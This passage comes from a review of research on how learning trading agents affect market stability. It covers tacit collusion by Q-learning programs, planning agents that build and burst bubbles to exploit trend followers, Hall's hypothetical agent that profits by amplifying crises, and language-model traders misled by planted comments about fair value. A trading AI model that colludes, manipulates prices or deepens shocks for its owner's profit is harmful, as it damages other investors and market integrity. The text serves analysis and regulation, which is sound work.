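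The researchers replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of scores, one for every combination of situation and order size. The situation consists of the last price, the last value and the current value. With 31 price levels, 10 possible values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 scores. After each round the program updates one of them:

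new score = 99% × old score + 1% × (profit + 95% × best score in the next situation)

At first the programs mostly choose orders at random, but as training goes on they increasingly choose the highest-scoring order. Each program is rewarded only for its own profit, and neither can see the other's orders or send it a message.

### Punishment when noise is low

When the noise traders place small orders, the last price reveals fairly well how hard the speculators traded. The programs then learned a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously while the price stayed moderate and aggressively after it had moved too far. Dou and colleagues explain how this comes about roughly as follows:

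1. While both programs choose at random, aggressive orders earn more on average, so they get higher scores.
2. As random choices become rarer, both programs trade aggressively. The price moves a long way each round, profits fall, and the scores for that situation fall too.
3. An aggressive order after a moderate price leads into this unprofitable situation, so its score gradually drops below that of a cautious order. Both programs switch to caution, which keeps prices moderate and profits high.

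After a large price movement, an aggressive order still has the highest score. That order acts as the punishment, although neither program reasons that its rival has cheated.

The programs earned about 10% more than they would have under competition, which was about three-quarters of the possible gain. A perfect cartel of two would earn 12.5% more (£18 million instead of £16 million in the example).

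Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single round. It gained and its rival lost, but in the next round both traded aggressively and both lost. In the second, the researchers removed the last price from the information the programs could use, and the extra profit disappeared.

### Shared over-caution when noise is high

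When there is a lot of noise, the last price is almost useless for detecting cheating, and the programs did not learn to punish it. They still earned more than they should have under competition, because both became too cautious.

Suppose a program places a large buy order just as noise traders happen to buy heavily. The price jumps and the program loses a lot of money. The score for that order drops so far that the program stops choosing it and never gathers the experience that would correct the score. A lucky gain raises the score only temporarily, because the program keeps repeating the order until the score returns to a realistic level. Bad luck lowers the scores of large orders the most, so the program gradually stops choosing them.

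Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and a repeat of the forced-trade experiment shows why. The agent that was forced to trade more aggressively made more money, and its rival did not react, but the forced agent still went back to its cautious order in the next round. This is a model failure by the definitions in the first section, because the agent fails to find the most profitable order. But because both agents make the same mistake, both owners benefit, mostly at the expense of the noise traders. An owner would not notice the mistake by comparing results with the rival's.

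Extra profits were highest when noise trading was very light or very heavy. The low-noise strategy also required many investors who ignore the news. Without them, the market maker adjusts prices more closely to the information in orders, so informed speculators have to trade less and noise dominates the price. The programs then became over-cautious even when noise trading was light.

Both kinds of collusion reduced liquidity and made prices less informative. This harms anyone who trades at those prices or uses them to judge what an asset is worth. The harm requires at least two agents, each with ordinary trading profit as its written objective.

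### Whether it would survive in a real market

The simulated programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds for their strategies to stabilize. At one second per round, 20 million rounds would fill more than three years of New York trading hours, and 50 billion would fill over 8,000 years. The counts are high partly because the test for stability was strict, requiring every strategy to stay the same for a million rounds. A firm can also train an agent in a simulator much faster than real time. The researchers finished each experiment within six hours on 400 processor cores. But their programs learned together, and agents that rival firms train separately might not share the same triggers when they meet.

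In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that a newer algorithm could reach collusion within 50,000 rounds, 400 times fewer than the fastest case in the trading study. In 36% of the simulations, the programs learned punishments that made a one-round deviation unprofitable. But Frick simulated two sellers setting prices for predictable customers, and a financial market is much noisier, so the result only partly answers the objection about training time.

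The small number of rivals is a more serious limitation. The trading study's main experiments have only two speculators, and its theory predicts that price-trigger collusion weakens as more join. Its formulas for competition and a cartel suggest that, with ten speculators, one that cheats on a perfect cartel could triple its profit for a round. Deterring it would take four rounds of full competition, as two would no longer be enough. Each speculator's order is also a smaller part of the total, so the price gives less information about who cheated. Shared over-caution does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on detecting cheating.

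Over-caution is more vulnerable to a better-trained competitor, which could trade aggressively and take the profit the others leave. Dou and colleagues reply that this would start a race to improve algorithms, leaving everyone with very little profit. When they let the programs choose how fast to learn, the programs could all settle on a cruder method. This reply isn't very persuasive for real markets, because each trading firm chooses its own algorithm and the first to find a better one has a good reason to use it.

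Competition may also fail if rivals buy the same technology. Dou and colleagues gave every speculator the same algorithm, which they say helps collusion but is not essential to it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* notes that a market can work well even if each trader is foolish, as long as their mistakes are independent. Agents that share training data or an underlying model may make the same mistakes at the same time. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) proves that very simple pricing programs can sustain high prices without punishment, because their separate experiments become statistically linked.

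In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) rejects the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers deny that there was any agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about ordinary usage, and perhaps about blame, but the effects on prices and liquidity are the same whatever the behavior is called. The lack of an agreement makes the problem harder for regulators, who usually detect collusion by looking for communication or shared intent.

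Evidence from real trading is scarce. Dou and colleagues cite research that linked pricing algorithms to higher prices in actual product markets, but they call their own study a proof of concept and accept that firms may use methods other than Q-learning. At the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026) defended simulations partly because data on AI trading are hard to get. He argued that simulation results carry over to real markets better than results from laboratory experiments with people. That is plausible only to the extent that firms use algorithms like the simulated ones.

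### Planning agents and trend followers

The colluding speculators traded too little, but in a later study, also led by researchers at the Wharton School, agents with the same profit objective learned to trade too much. They profited at the expense of positive-feedback traders, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

Suppose, for example, that a company's prospects don't change, but each million shares bought raises its share price by £1 and each million sold lowers it by £1. Speculators buy 2 million shares, which takes the price from £100 to £102. If nobody reacts, selling the shares takes the price back to £100 and the speculators gain nothing. But if trend followers respond to the rise by buying 3 million shares, the price goes up to £105. The speculators then sell, and the price falls to £103. They bought at an average of £101 and sold at an average of £104,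 so they make £6 million. When the trend followers eventually sell, the price returns to £100 and they have lost the £6 million that the speculators made.

Several speculators acting together can move the price further, but *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles to their cooperation. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator would rather sell before the others, so a plan to wait tends to fail. If no large bubble forms, the others cannot easily punish a speculator who did not join in.

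The agents in the simulations overcame both obstacles. They used reinforcement learning with an explicit planning module, which works out how current trades will affect later opportunities. Without communicating, they learned to buy together, create a bubble and coordinate their selling, using a more elaborate version of the price-trigger rule. They also learned the reverse, pushing a price too low and profiting when it recovered. Goldstein described the sell-off as a "crash-like reversal" and reported more volatile prices and a more fragile market.

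This simulation is the closest evidence so far that agents rewarded only for profit can learn to destabilise a market. The result depends on strong feedback trading and on arbitrageurs who lack the money to correct the price. Real trend followers might also change their methods after losing money a few times. Goldstein noted that in early theoretical work, human traders have an advantage over AI in many cases, so real people may be harder for the agents to exploit than the simulated traders were.

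### Hall's agent that gains from instability

In his 2024 speech, Hall described a hypothetical trading agent called Flo. Flo studies the behaviour and constraints of other traders and largely ignores what assets are worth. It learns that it can profit from sudden shifts in supply and demand, and then that it can make such shifts larger or more likely. At the extreme, it learns that it profits most when the market is unstable, so it amplifies any shock. Its trades on a normal day might show no sign of this behaviour.

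Hall presented Flo as a thought experiment about future systems and said he saw nothing like it in the market at the time. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no risk to the financial system from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A year later he warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

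Some of the capabilities Flo would need already exist. High-frequency programs predict other traders' orders by analysing the queue of orders at the exchange, or by placing small orders and watching the response. Hall also cites research suggesting that neural networks can predict short-term price movements from such data. Human traders can also profit from making a shock worse, which is one reason for laws against market abuse. The evidence that software can learn to profit this way comes only from simulation, in the planning study.

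Some evidence also suggests that an agent that looks harmless can react sharply to shocks. Dou and colleagues disturbed the price in their low-noise market after the programs had finished learning. A disturbance equal to 0.25% of a speculator's typical order produced no reaction on average. At 2.5% the programs switched to aggressive trading, and at 15% they reacted about as strongly. Someone who watched only quiet rounds would not have seen this reaction. In the 2.5% case, the price was further from its usual level in the round after the disturbance than during it. Unlike Flo, the programs lost money by reacting, and their aggressive trading moved the price closer to the asset's true value. The reaction faded after about two rounds.

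The weakest part of the argument is how Flo would learn to exploit a real crisis. Reinforcement learning needs many examples, and crises are rare. This rarity hides an agent's faults from its owner, but it would also make it hard for the agent to learn that a crisis can be profitable. Hall does not explain how Flo overcomes this problem. Flo might learn tactics from small, frequent shocks and apply them to a large one, but they may not work in a crisis. It might also train in a simulated market where crises are common. A firm could build such a simulator to make its agent safer, but if the reward still counted only profit, the agent could learn that making a crisis worse is profitable. A language model might not need the simulator, because its training data includes accounts of traders who made fortunes in past crises.

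## Many agents whose objectives are unstable together

The agents in the previous section made money at others' expense. A market can also crash when every agent follows an objective that protects its owner and would be harmless if only one agent had it. Usually, falling prices trigger sales, which push prices down further. Investors experienced this feedback in 1987 and 2007, and researchers have recently used models to study whether learning agents would reduce it or make it worse.

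### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a popular way for pension funds and other large investors to limit their losses on shares. The investor chose a floor, the lowest value the portfolio should reach, and moved money between shares and cash by formula. A simple version is

money in shares = m × (value of portfolio − floor)

Suppose a pension fund has £100 million, a floor of £80 million and m = 3, so it holds £60 million of shares and £40 million of cash. If shares fall by 10%, the portfolio is worth £94 million and the formula allows £42 million of shares. The fund still holds £54 million of shares, so it sells £12 million. If shares rise, it buys. The fund stays above its floor unless prices fall by more than a third before it can trade.

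For one fund this is a sensible objective. The danger depends on how many others follow similar formulas. The independent researcher Saurabh Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives the total effect when prices fall in proportion to sales:

total fall = initial fall / (1 − k)

When prices fall 1%, the funds sell, and their sales push prices down a further k%. The value of k grows with m and with the amount of money under the rule, and it shrinks as liquidity improves. Each further fall triggers more sales, so an initial fall of 4% becomes 5% in total if k is 0.2, 8% if k is 0.5 and 20% if k is 0.8. One fund's own sales add almost nothing to k, so the rule would appear to work in a back-test of that fund alone.

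In October 1987, portfolio insurance formulas governed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, according to Kohli, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Economists disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed, partly because prices also fell sharply that month in countries where few investors used it.

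Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland argued in 1990 that the trouble came largely from other investors not knowing why the sellers were selling. Investors who see heavy selling may suspect that the sellers have bad news, and will then buy only at a much lower price. They would have less reason to hold back if they knew that the sales came from a formula. Leland had helped to invent portfolio insurance, so he had a stake in this argument, but it is plausible. However, traders like Hall's, who study supply and demand, could use the news of a forced sale to sell first, so publishing the sellers' plans helps only if enough of the people who read them want to buy.

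The objective was also flawed in itself, because it relied on buyers being available near the current price on the very days when all the other insured funds wanted to sell.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

The quantitative funds that lost money in August 2007 had little exposure to the market as a whole. They bought shares that their models rated as cheap and sold short (borrowed and sold) a similar amount of shares rated as expensive. The gains on each pound invested were small, so the funds used leverage to increase them.

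Suppose such a fund has £10 million of capital, has bought £40 million of shares and has sold another £40 million short. If the bought shares fall by 1% and the shorted ones rise by 1%, the fund loses £0.8 million. To keep its positions at eight times its capital, it has to cut them from £80 million to £73.6 million. It sells some of the shares it bought and buys back some of those it shorted. These trades move both sets of prices against every other fund with the same positions, though the market index may barely move.

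Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo studied the episode by simulating a simple strategy of buying shares that had recently lagged and shorting those that had recently led. The strategy lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August and regained 5.92% on 10 August. A fund with positions four times as large would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. Khandani and Lo suggested that one large fund started the trouble by closing its positions quickly, and that others with similar positions then had to reduce their leverage. They inferred this mainly from returns and could not see which funds held which positions.

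Funds' ignorance of one another's positions probably mattered more here than in 1987. As with LTCM, funds could not infer those positions from past prices, and a fund that had known them would presumably have borrowed less. But the objective also mattered, because once the selling had begun, each fund did better by selling before the others, and knowing how crowded the trade was would have strengthened that incentive. The recovery on 10 August suggests that some funds lost money by obeying their leverage limits, though a fund could have ignored those limits only if its lenders were willing to wait.

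### Two markets with the same volatility

Feedback of this kind can be hard to detect. Irene Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, models a cryptocurrency exchange where a fixed formula sets the price from the amounts of two assets in a shared pool. Each purchase raises the price and each sale lowers it. The return in period t is

r(t) = β × D(t−1) + η(t)

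D(t−1) is +1 if the previous return was positive and −1 if it was negative. η(t) is the random effect of news, with typical size s. The strength of the feedback is β = λ × (h − a), where h is how much trend-followers trade in each period, a is how much arbitrageurs trade against the last move, and λ converts trades into price changes. When trend-followers trade more than arbitrageurs, β is positive and one fall tends to lead to another; when they trade less, β is negative and falls tend to reverse.

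Suppose news follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, s is 1%, and β is either +1% or −1%.

| | Trend-followers dominate | Arbitrageurs dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility per period | 1.41% | 1.41% |
| Periods with a fall | 50% | 50% |
| Periods with a fall of more than 1% | 26% | 26% |
| Chance that another fall follows a fall | 84% | 16% |
| Average run of falls | 6.3 periods | 1.2 periods |
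| Average run of falls of more than 1% | 2.0 periods | 1.02 periods |

The two markets produce the same returns in a different order. Volatility, value at risk, the frequency of large losses and the average loss in the worst 1% of periods are therefore identical in both, as is any other measure that ignores the order. Trading volume is also the same. A reward with a risk term based on σ², like the one in the first section, would penalize an agent by the same amount in either market.

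In Aldridge's figures of 6.3 and 1.2 periods, any fall counts as stress, however small. The gap is much narrower when only larger falls count, as the last row shows.

Measures that depend on the order of returns can separate the two markets. The variance of two-period returns is 58% higher than for independent returns in the trend-following market, and 58% lower in the other. Aldridge proves that with feedback this strong, counting how often consecutive returns have the same sign in 27 observations is enough to tell the markets apart with at most a 5% chance of error. If the feedback is only a tenth as strong as the news, the same guarantee requires about 2,700 observations.

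Studying a single trend-following agent would not reveal the problem. Aldridge's trend-follower can be fully invested, half invested or out of the market, and it moves down one level after each fall. Its own run of serious losses can therefore last at most two periods, but its sales help to prolong everyone else's.

### Why profit-seekers join the herd

In a second version of the model, Aldridge adds profit-seeking agents that can each ride, lean, or stay out. Riding means trading in the direction of the last price move and closing the position one period later, and leaning means taking the opposite position. The agents' own effect on the price cancels out of their average profit, so they can gain only from the trend-followers, who keep trading regardless of what they earn.

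Consider a rider who buys after a rise. The trend-followers are buying too, and half of their effect on the price, λh/2, comes after the rider's purchase. If the direction persists, they buy again in the next period and add another λh/2 before the rider sells. If it reverses, they sell and take λh/2 away. The rider therefore gains either λh or nothing, apart from news that averages out to zero, and the expected profit is

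λ × h × q − fee

where q is the chance that the direction persists. An agent that leans loses λ × h × q and pays the fee as well. Leaning never pays, so nobody who wants a profit does it.

Each additional rider also makes the direction more likely to persist, which increases the other riders' profits. Participation therefore tends to go to one extreme or the other. In Aldridge's example, λ and s are 1, h is 0.3, the fee is 0.2 and the riders have at most 1 unit of capital, which puts the tipping point at about 0.21. When 15% of the learning agents' capital was riding initially, the share fell to under 1%, and when 40% was riding, it rose to 98%. With all the capital riding, the average run of falls lengthens from 2.62 periods to 3.59. Aldridge's riders only have to learn which choice is more profitable, whereas the speculators who exploited trend-followers in the previous section had to plan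 ahead and coordinate.

### Why market makers leave suddenly and return late

Market makers can afford to trade against the herd because they earn a spread for doing so. In a third version of the model, they take the other side of the trend-followers' orders and hold the position for one period. Their expected profit per unit is

spread − λ × h × q

Market makers' trades dampen the start of each new trend, which reduces q. When there are no riders, market makers shorten the average run of falls from 2.62 periods to 2.00.

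Suppose the spread is 0.2 and the riders' capital gradually grows, which increases q. When their capital reaches 0.51, the market makers' profit falls to zero. If any market makers then leave, q rises further and the rest lose money, so they all leave at once. The average run of falls jumps from 3.00 periods to 3.37. If the riders' capital then drops back to 0.50, the market makers stay away, because without them q is too high. They return only when the riders' capital falls below 0.21. The 0.30 difference between the two thresholds equals the volume of trend-followers' orders that the market makers used to absorb.

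A uniform fee on all trades can drive the riders out, and in the example with the tipping point, any fee above about 0.216 would do so. But agents that lean would pay it too, so the fee never gives anyone a reason to trade against the herd, and the trend-followers continue as before. A rebate paid only to market makers does give them a reason to. By Aldridge's equations, raising their earnings per unit from 0.20 to 0.21 moves the point at which they leave from 0.51 to 0.77 and the point at which they return from 0.21 to 0.47. If they earned more than about 0.217 per unit, they would never leave, however much capital the riders had.

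The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Thresholds that shift this much when one number changes by 5% are unlikely to be a good guide to a real market. The analysis also leaves out the cost of the rebate, which exchanges usually cover by charging other traders.

### The model's assumptions and the cryptocurrency data

The model has no fundamental value or outside price, so an arbitrageur cannot buy an underpriced asset and wait for it to recover, which is the most common reason for trading against a herd. Aldridge acknowledges that arbitrage with an outside market could provide the resistance to herding that the model lacks. The model also assumes that news has the same typical size in every period, that prices respond in proportion to trades and that nobody borrows. Market makers care only about their average profit, so the risk of a very large loss does not deter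 them.

The agents herd because they are rewarded more for following recent price moves than for making a profit. Few owners would deliberately choose such an objective, although a fund with portfolio insurance also sells after prices fall and buys after they rise.

In a companion study, *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained agents on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies, AAVE, Ethereum Classic and SUI, from March 2024 to February 2026. Some agents had the bonus for following trends. Others had a bonus for trading a lot, as a rough imitation of manipulators, and a cautious group had extra penalties for volatility and trading. The trend-followers had the most frequent spells of heavy losses but the shortest ones, which fits the two-period limit in the theory. The imitation manipulators had the fewest spells, but theirs lasted the longest.

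This is weak evidence about markets, because each agent traded alone at recorded prices that did not respond to its orders. The results also rest on one training run per setting and on visual inspection of charts, although another part of the paper mentions five runs. Two of the cautious agents learned to hold nothing.

The prices offer little support for the model. If trend-followers had dominated, hourly returns would have tended to repeat their sign, raising the variance of two-hour returns. That variance was only 1.0% to 1.7% higher than independent returns would give, too little to distinguish from chance. Hours with falls of more than 2% did come in slightly longer runs than chance would produce, but Aldridge attributes this to turbulent hours clustering, which the model excludes. Feedback could still have been strong in a few of the 17,000 hours without showing up in the average. All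 three currencies had their worst hour at the same time, on 10 October 2025, when AAVE fell by about 15%, SUI by 25% and Ethereum Classic by 32%. Hourly prices are not enough to tell how much of that came from forced or trend-following sales.

### Running before the others

Aldridge's agents react to past prices, but agents can also sell because they expect others to sell. Danielsson and Uthemann model this in a 2025 version of *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*. Each trader either stays or runs, for example by selling an asset or withdrawing a loan. A crisis happens if the share of traders who run exceeds the system's resilience, θ. Staying costs c and earns b if there is no crisis, while running costs and earns nothing.

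A trader who is undecided between staying and running thinks any proportion of the others, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely to run. The chance of avoiding a crisis is then θ, so staying is worthwhile only if b × θ is more than c. Crises therefore happen whenever θ is below c/b. If b is twice c, this threshold is 0.5.

Better information leaves the threshold unchanged but makes behaviour near it more abrupt, so that almost everyone runs or almost nobody does. One benefit is that fewer traders run from a sound system. Shared information is more troubling, because if AI agents all rely on the same data, whether a crisis happens may depend only on what they expect of one another.

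Speed does move the threshold. Suppose people who run get out in time with probability p, while AI agents always do. If AI agents make up a share μ of all traders, then

threshold = (c/b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

With c/b at 0.5 and p at 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 in a market of people, 0.40 if half the traders are AI agents and 0.50 if all of them are. A system with a resilience of 0.35 survives in the first market and fails in the other two. Yet every agent does what its owner would want, which is to leave a failing system in time.

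Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI makes crises faster and more severe. Their formula instead supports the claim that AI makes crises more likely, because the model does not represent time and treats all crises as equally bad. The argument for greater speed is that software can do in minutes what takes people days.

In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Hao Yang (2024) let learning agents play a similar game. Two speculators, using the same simple Q-learning method as in the collusion study, decide whether to attack a currency with a fixed exchange rate. An attack costs 18. In this game, θ measures the pressure on the currency. If θ is between 0 and 100, the attack succeeds only if both speculators take part, and each then receives θ. If θ is above 100, one attacker is enough.

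When θ stayed the same from round to round, the agents nearly always learned to attack if θ was above 36 and to hold back if it was below. At 36, attacking breaks even for a speculator who thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will attack too. Yang cites a comparable experiment in which people coordinated on the attack only 12% of the time.

Yang then gave each agent a noisy private signal of θ and ran 1,000 simulated sessions for each setting. The agents attacked more readily than people had in earlier laboratory experiments when signals were poor, which made crises more likely, and less readily when signals were good. Part of this reflects Yang's choice of 50 as the average θ, which meant that attacking was a good choice for a speculator without useful information. Agents that saw only an irrelevant public signal always attacked. Yang takes this as evidence that they are susceptible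 to market sentiment, but for the same reason, an agent that correctly ignored the signal would have attacked too.

### Traders that disrupt one another's learning

Learning agents can also harm a market without all selling at once. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, simulated markets for ten large American shares, one at a time. In each simulation, one, two or five agents divided their money between the share and a safe asset, and their trades moved the share's price. The agents used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces Q-learning's table of scores. For comparison, the researchers calculated what ideal traders would do if they knew exactly how prices formed.

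The learning traders improved the market in some ways. When five of them had combined wealth equal to 10% of the share's total value, volatility fell by 3.1% and public information became less useful for predicting returns. Ideal traders would have reduced volatility by 4.6%. But liquidity was slightly lower than in a market without AI traders, whereas ideal traders would have improved it greatly. An ideal trader recognises a temporary burst of selling and buys, expecting a quick recovery, but the learning traders tended to treat the lower price as a sign of a longer-lasting fall in demand. The drop in liquidity was small compared with the differences between shares, so the evidence that the learning traders failed to improve liquidity is stronger than the evidence that they reduced it.

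The owners also did badly. In this setting, the five traders lost about 1.8% per period on average, while ideal traders would have gained 1.2%.

Gufler and colleagues attribute this partly to how agents train. Each agent experiments with random trades, which move the price and add noise to the results the others learn from. To measure this effect, the researchers trained one agent beside four ideal traders and another beside four other learning agents, then tested both against the same opponents. The agent trained beside ideal traders earned returns 2.8% higher. In a separate breakdown, the researchers attribute only about one percentage point of the three-point gap between learning and ideal traders to noise. The greater difficulty appears to have been learning how best to trade against the other agents. They acknowledge that real firms do less of their training in live markets, which should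 weaken the effect of noise.

### Automated wealth managers

The closest modern counterpart to portfolio insurance may be software that manages savings for ordinary clients. Kohli simulated a market in which each client has an agent that takes its view of the market from one of a few AI models, checks the client's risk every day and trades immediately. Half the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises. About 30% of the agents halve their holdings when the client's portfolio is more than 15% below its peak. Both rules are meant to protect the client. Kohli based the market on the daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022.

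The main result is that, in the worst 1% of cases, the agents' own trades caused a five-day fall of 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with a conventional automated adviser, which had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on different days for different clients. Annual volatility hardly changed, rising from 19.5% without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

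Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market and found that the danger was greatest in fast crashes. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, but they made the 2008 low slightly shallower because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

Replacing a dominant provider that served 80% of clients with ten equal ones made practically no difference to the risk, so the risk did not come from many clients sharing one AI model. A model's assessments mostly move money between shares, whereas a risk rule takes money out of all shares together. Giving clients different risk settings reduced the worst-case fall by 52%, and spreading each trade over five days reduced it by 24%. Combining both measures with a cap on the agents' total trading reduced it by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients.

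The number of providers did matter when one of them made a mistake. A falsely pessimistic reading of the news by the provider with 80% of clients pushed the market down by 1.05%. The same mistake by one of ten equal providers pushed it down by 0.19%.

Kohli also used 240 simulated economies with different settings to test which measures a supervisor could have used as a warning. An index built from the agents' combined trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in later worst-case falls. The agents' share of the market explained 23% of that variation, and the concentration of AI providers explained none of it.

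The simulated agents follow rules and are not real language models. Other investors appear only through a formula for how trades move prices, so nobody can buy cheap shares or sell ahead of the agents. The size of the effect is also uncertain. At 5% of the market, the ratio to the conventional adviser was 1.82 ± 0.79, and what seems to be the same baseline produced a worst-case fall of 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another.

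### Whether language models follow the crowd

Some experiments suggest that language models would steady a market. In a Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models made more rational decisions than people had, and relied mainly on private information instead of market trends. More AI advice could therefore lead to fewer bubbles.

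The written objective affected this result. When the instructions explicitly told the models to maximise profit, Hansen and Lee could induce them to herd in situations where herding was the best choice. Herding can be the best choice because other traders' decisions can reflect better information than one's own. Hansen and Lee think such herding improves market discipline but could still affect financial stability.

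*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also reports mostly calm markets. When language models traded with each other, prices generally settled near fundamental value, without the booms and busts that human traders produce in the same kind of experiment. But the models finished with more similar amounts of money than people do, which suggests that their strategies varied less.

Other simulations are less reassuring. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes simulated markets in which trading by GPT agents produced bubble-like swings, and a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread and became self-fulfilling. It also cites evidence that similar prompts lead to correlated trading and that models copy analysts' ratings when these appear in their instructions. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds strong behavioural biases in a market of only AI traders,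 and a tighter link between what the agents said they expected and how they traded. Although that link would help when the agents' expectations were right, it would be dangerous if many of them were wrong in the same way.

*Machine Spirits* (2026) suggests that earlier experiments may have had calm results because their agents were too similar. In its market of six agents and fifty periods, different models behaved very differently.

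### What might reconcile the results

In a simulation from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), the same kind of agent produced both the calm and the unstable outcome. Language models traded one asset alongside noise traders, and each model received an estimate of the asset's fair value. The true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The larger the models' share of the market, the more closely the price followed the true value.

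The researchers then gave every model eight comments in every round, all asserting that the fair-value estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With these comments, the price became less accurate as the share of language models increased. When they were the only traders, the average error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The comparison with noise traders is a little unfair to the models, because comments could not mislead the noise traders. People who read the same comments might have made the same mistake as the models.

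This helps explain how Hansen and Lee's findings and the worries about synchronised trading can both be right. Hansen and Lee's experiments test whether an agent copies other traders. The agents in the misinformation experiment had no need to copy anyone, because they had all read the same comments. Kohli's wealth managers also sell together without copying each other, because they have similar risk rules.

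Adding agents does not necessarily average out such shared errors. The earlier formula for LTCM's correlated positions also applies to agents' errors. If each agent's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, adding agents never reduces the variance of the average error below ρ × σ².

Ross and colleagues tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of each decision that the gap between price and value did not explain. They estimated the variance of this part, σ², at 0.021, of which 0.010, or about half, would remain however many models were added. More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to their similarity. In Kohli's simulation, adding providers also gave little protection, but the simulation used the estimate from Ross and colleagues as an input, so the two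 studies are not fully independent.

The experiments also differ in whether traders know what the asset is worth. An agent with a reliable estimate of value can buy after the price falls and wait. Aldridge's agents have no such estimate and can only follow the herd, get paid to oppose it, or stay out.

Correctly estimating what its shares are worth does not protect an agent that has to sell them. In August 2007, some funds probably valued their shares correctly, since prices recovered so quickly, but sold them anyway to reduce their leverage. To test language models for this weakness, an experiment would have to give them borrowed money, a limit on losses and rivals with the same limit.

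## Writing and testing objectives for losses the data do not contain

An owner cannot control what other traders hold, but can choose the agent's reward, its training markets, the limits on it and the tests it has to pass. Each of these can add information about crises that data from calm markets lack, but each also relies on somebody's guess about what a crisis would look like.

### Penalising the worst losses

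Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst given share of cases. An owner who cares about the worst 1% of days can write

objective = average return − λ × CVaR(1%)

where λ again sets how cautious the agent is. CVaR improves on value at risk, the measure that LTCM used, because it counts how large the extreme losses are. If a strategy loses half its money on one day in 200 and never loses otherwise, its 1% value at risk is zero, because it loses on fewer than 1% of days. Its 1% CVaR is 25%, because half of the worst 1% of days bring a loss of 50%. Unlike the Sharpe ratio, CVaR also doesn't punish an exceptionally good year.

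Historical data can give a poor estimate of CVaR because they contain few extreme days. Ten years have about 2,500 trading days, so the worst 1% is 25 days, perhaps none of them from a crisis. Suppose a version of the crash insurance strategy loses 0.1% on its ordinary bad days and 75% on a crash day, which comes once in 2,500 days on average. There is a 37% chance that a ten-year history contains no crash, and the measured CVaR is then 0.1%. If the history contains one crash, CVaR is 3.1%, and that one day accounts for 97% of it. An optimiser can also lower the measured CVaR by picking whichever strategy happened to hold the right assets on those 25 days.

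The owner can add an invented crash to the data, but then has to choose its probability. This strategy's CVaR is 1.6% if the daily probability is 0.02%, and 7.6% if it is 0.1%. The owner cannot tell from a calm history which probability is right. CVaR also ignores the order of losses, as volatility does.

### Training against the worst market

Another approach needs no probabilities. The owner lists a set of possible markets and looks for the strategy with the best result in whichever of them suits it least:

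best strategy = the one that maximises (lowest average reward in any market in the set)

This can be far too cautious. If prices fall in even one market in the set, the best choice for an agent that can only buy and hold is to hold nothing. The method suits market making better, because a market maker can earn its spread whether prices rise or fall.

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, let a second learning program, the adversary, choose the market conditions and rewarded it for the market maker's losses. At each of 200 steps, the adversary could set the direction of the price drift, how often orders arrived, and how quickly trading fell as the market maker's quotes moved away from the current price. An adversary that controlled only the drift learned to push the price down whenever the market maker held stock and up whenever it owed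 stock, and the market maker learned to hold less.

| Training | Average final wealth | Typical variation in wealth | Wealth divided by variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed market | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 |
| Random markets | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 |
| Adversary controls price drift | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 |
| Adversary controls order arrivals | 66.9 | 13.1 | 5.11 |
| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 |
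| One fixed market, small penalty on stock held | 66.1 | 7.4 | 8.94 |

All these figures come from tests in the fixed market, so they show what caution costs in ordinary conditions. Training against the full adversary reduced average wealth by about 3% and its variation by almost half. An adversary that controlled only order arrivals did not help, because it kept orders scarce, which reduced profits but gave the market maker no reason to hold less stock.

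The last row makes the method look less impressive, because a small penalty on stock achieved most of the improvement without an adversary. Adversarial training removed the need to write that penalty, but someone still had to let the adversary move the price. The simulation also contains nothing like a crash, since volatility never changes and the largest possible drift moves a price of 100 by 5 over a whole run.

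### Later tests of adversarial training

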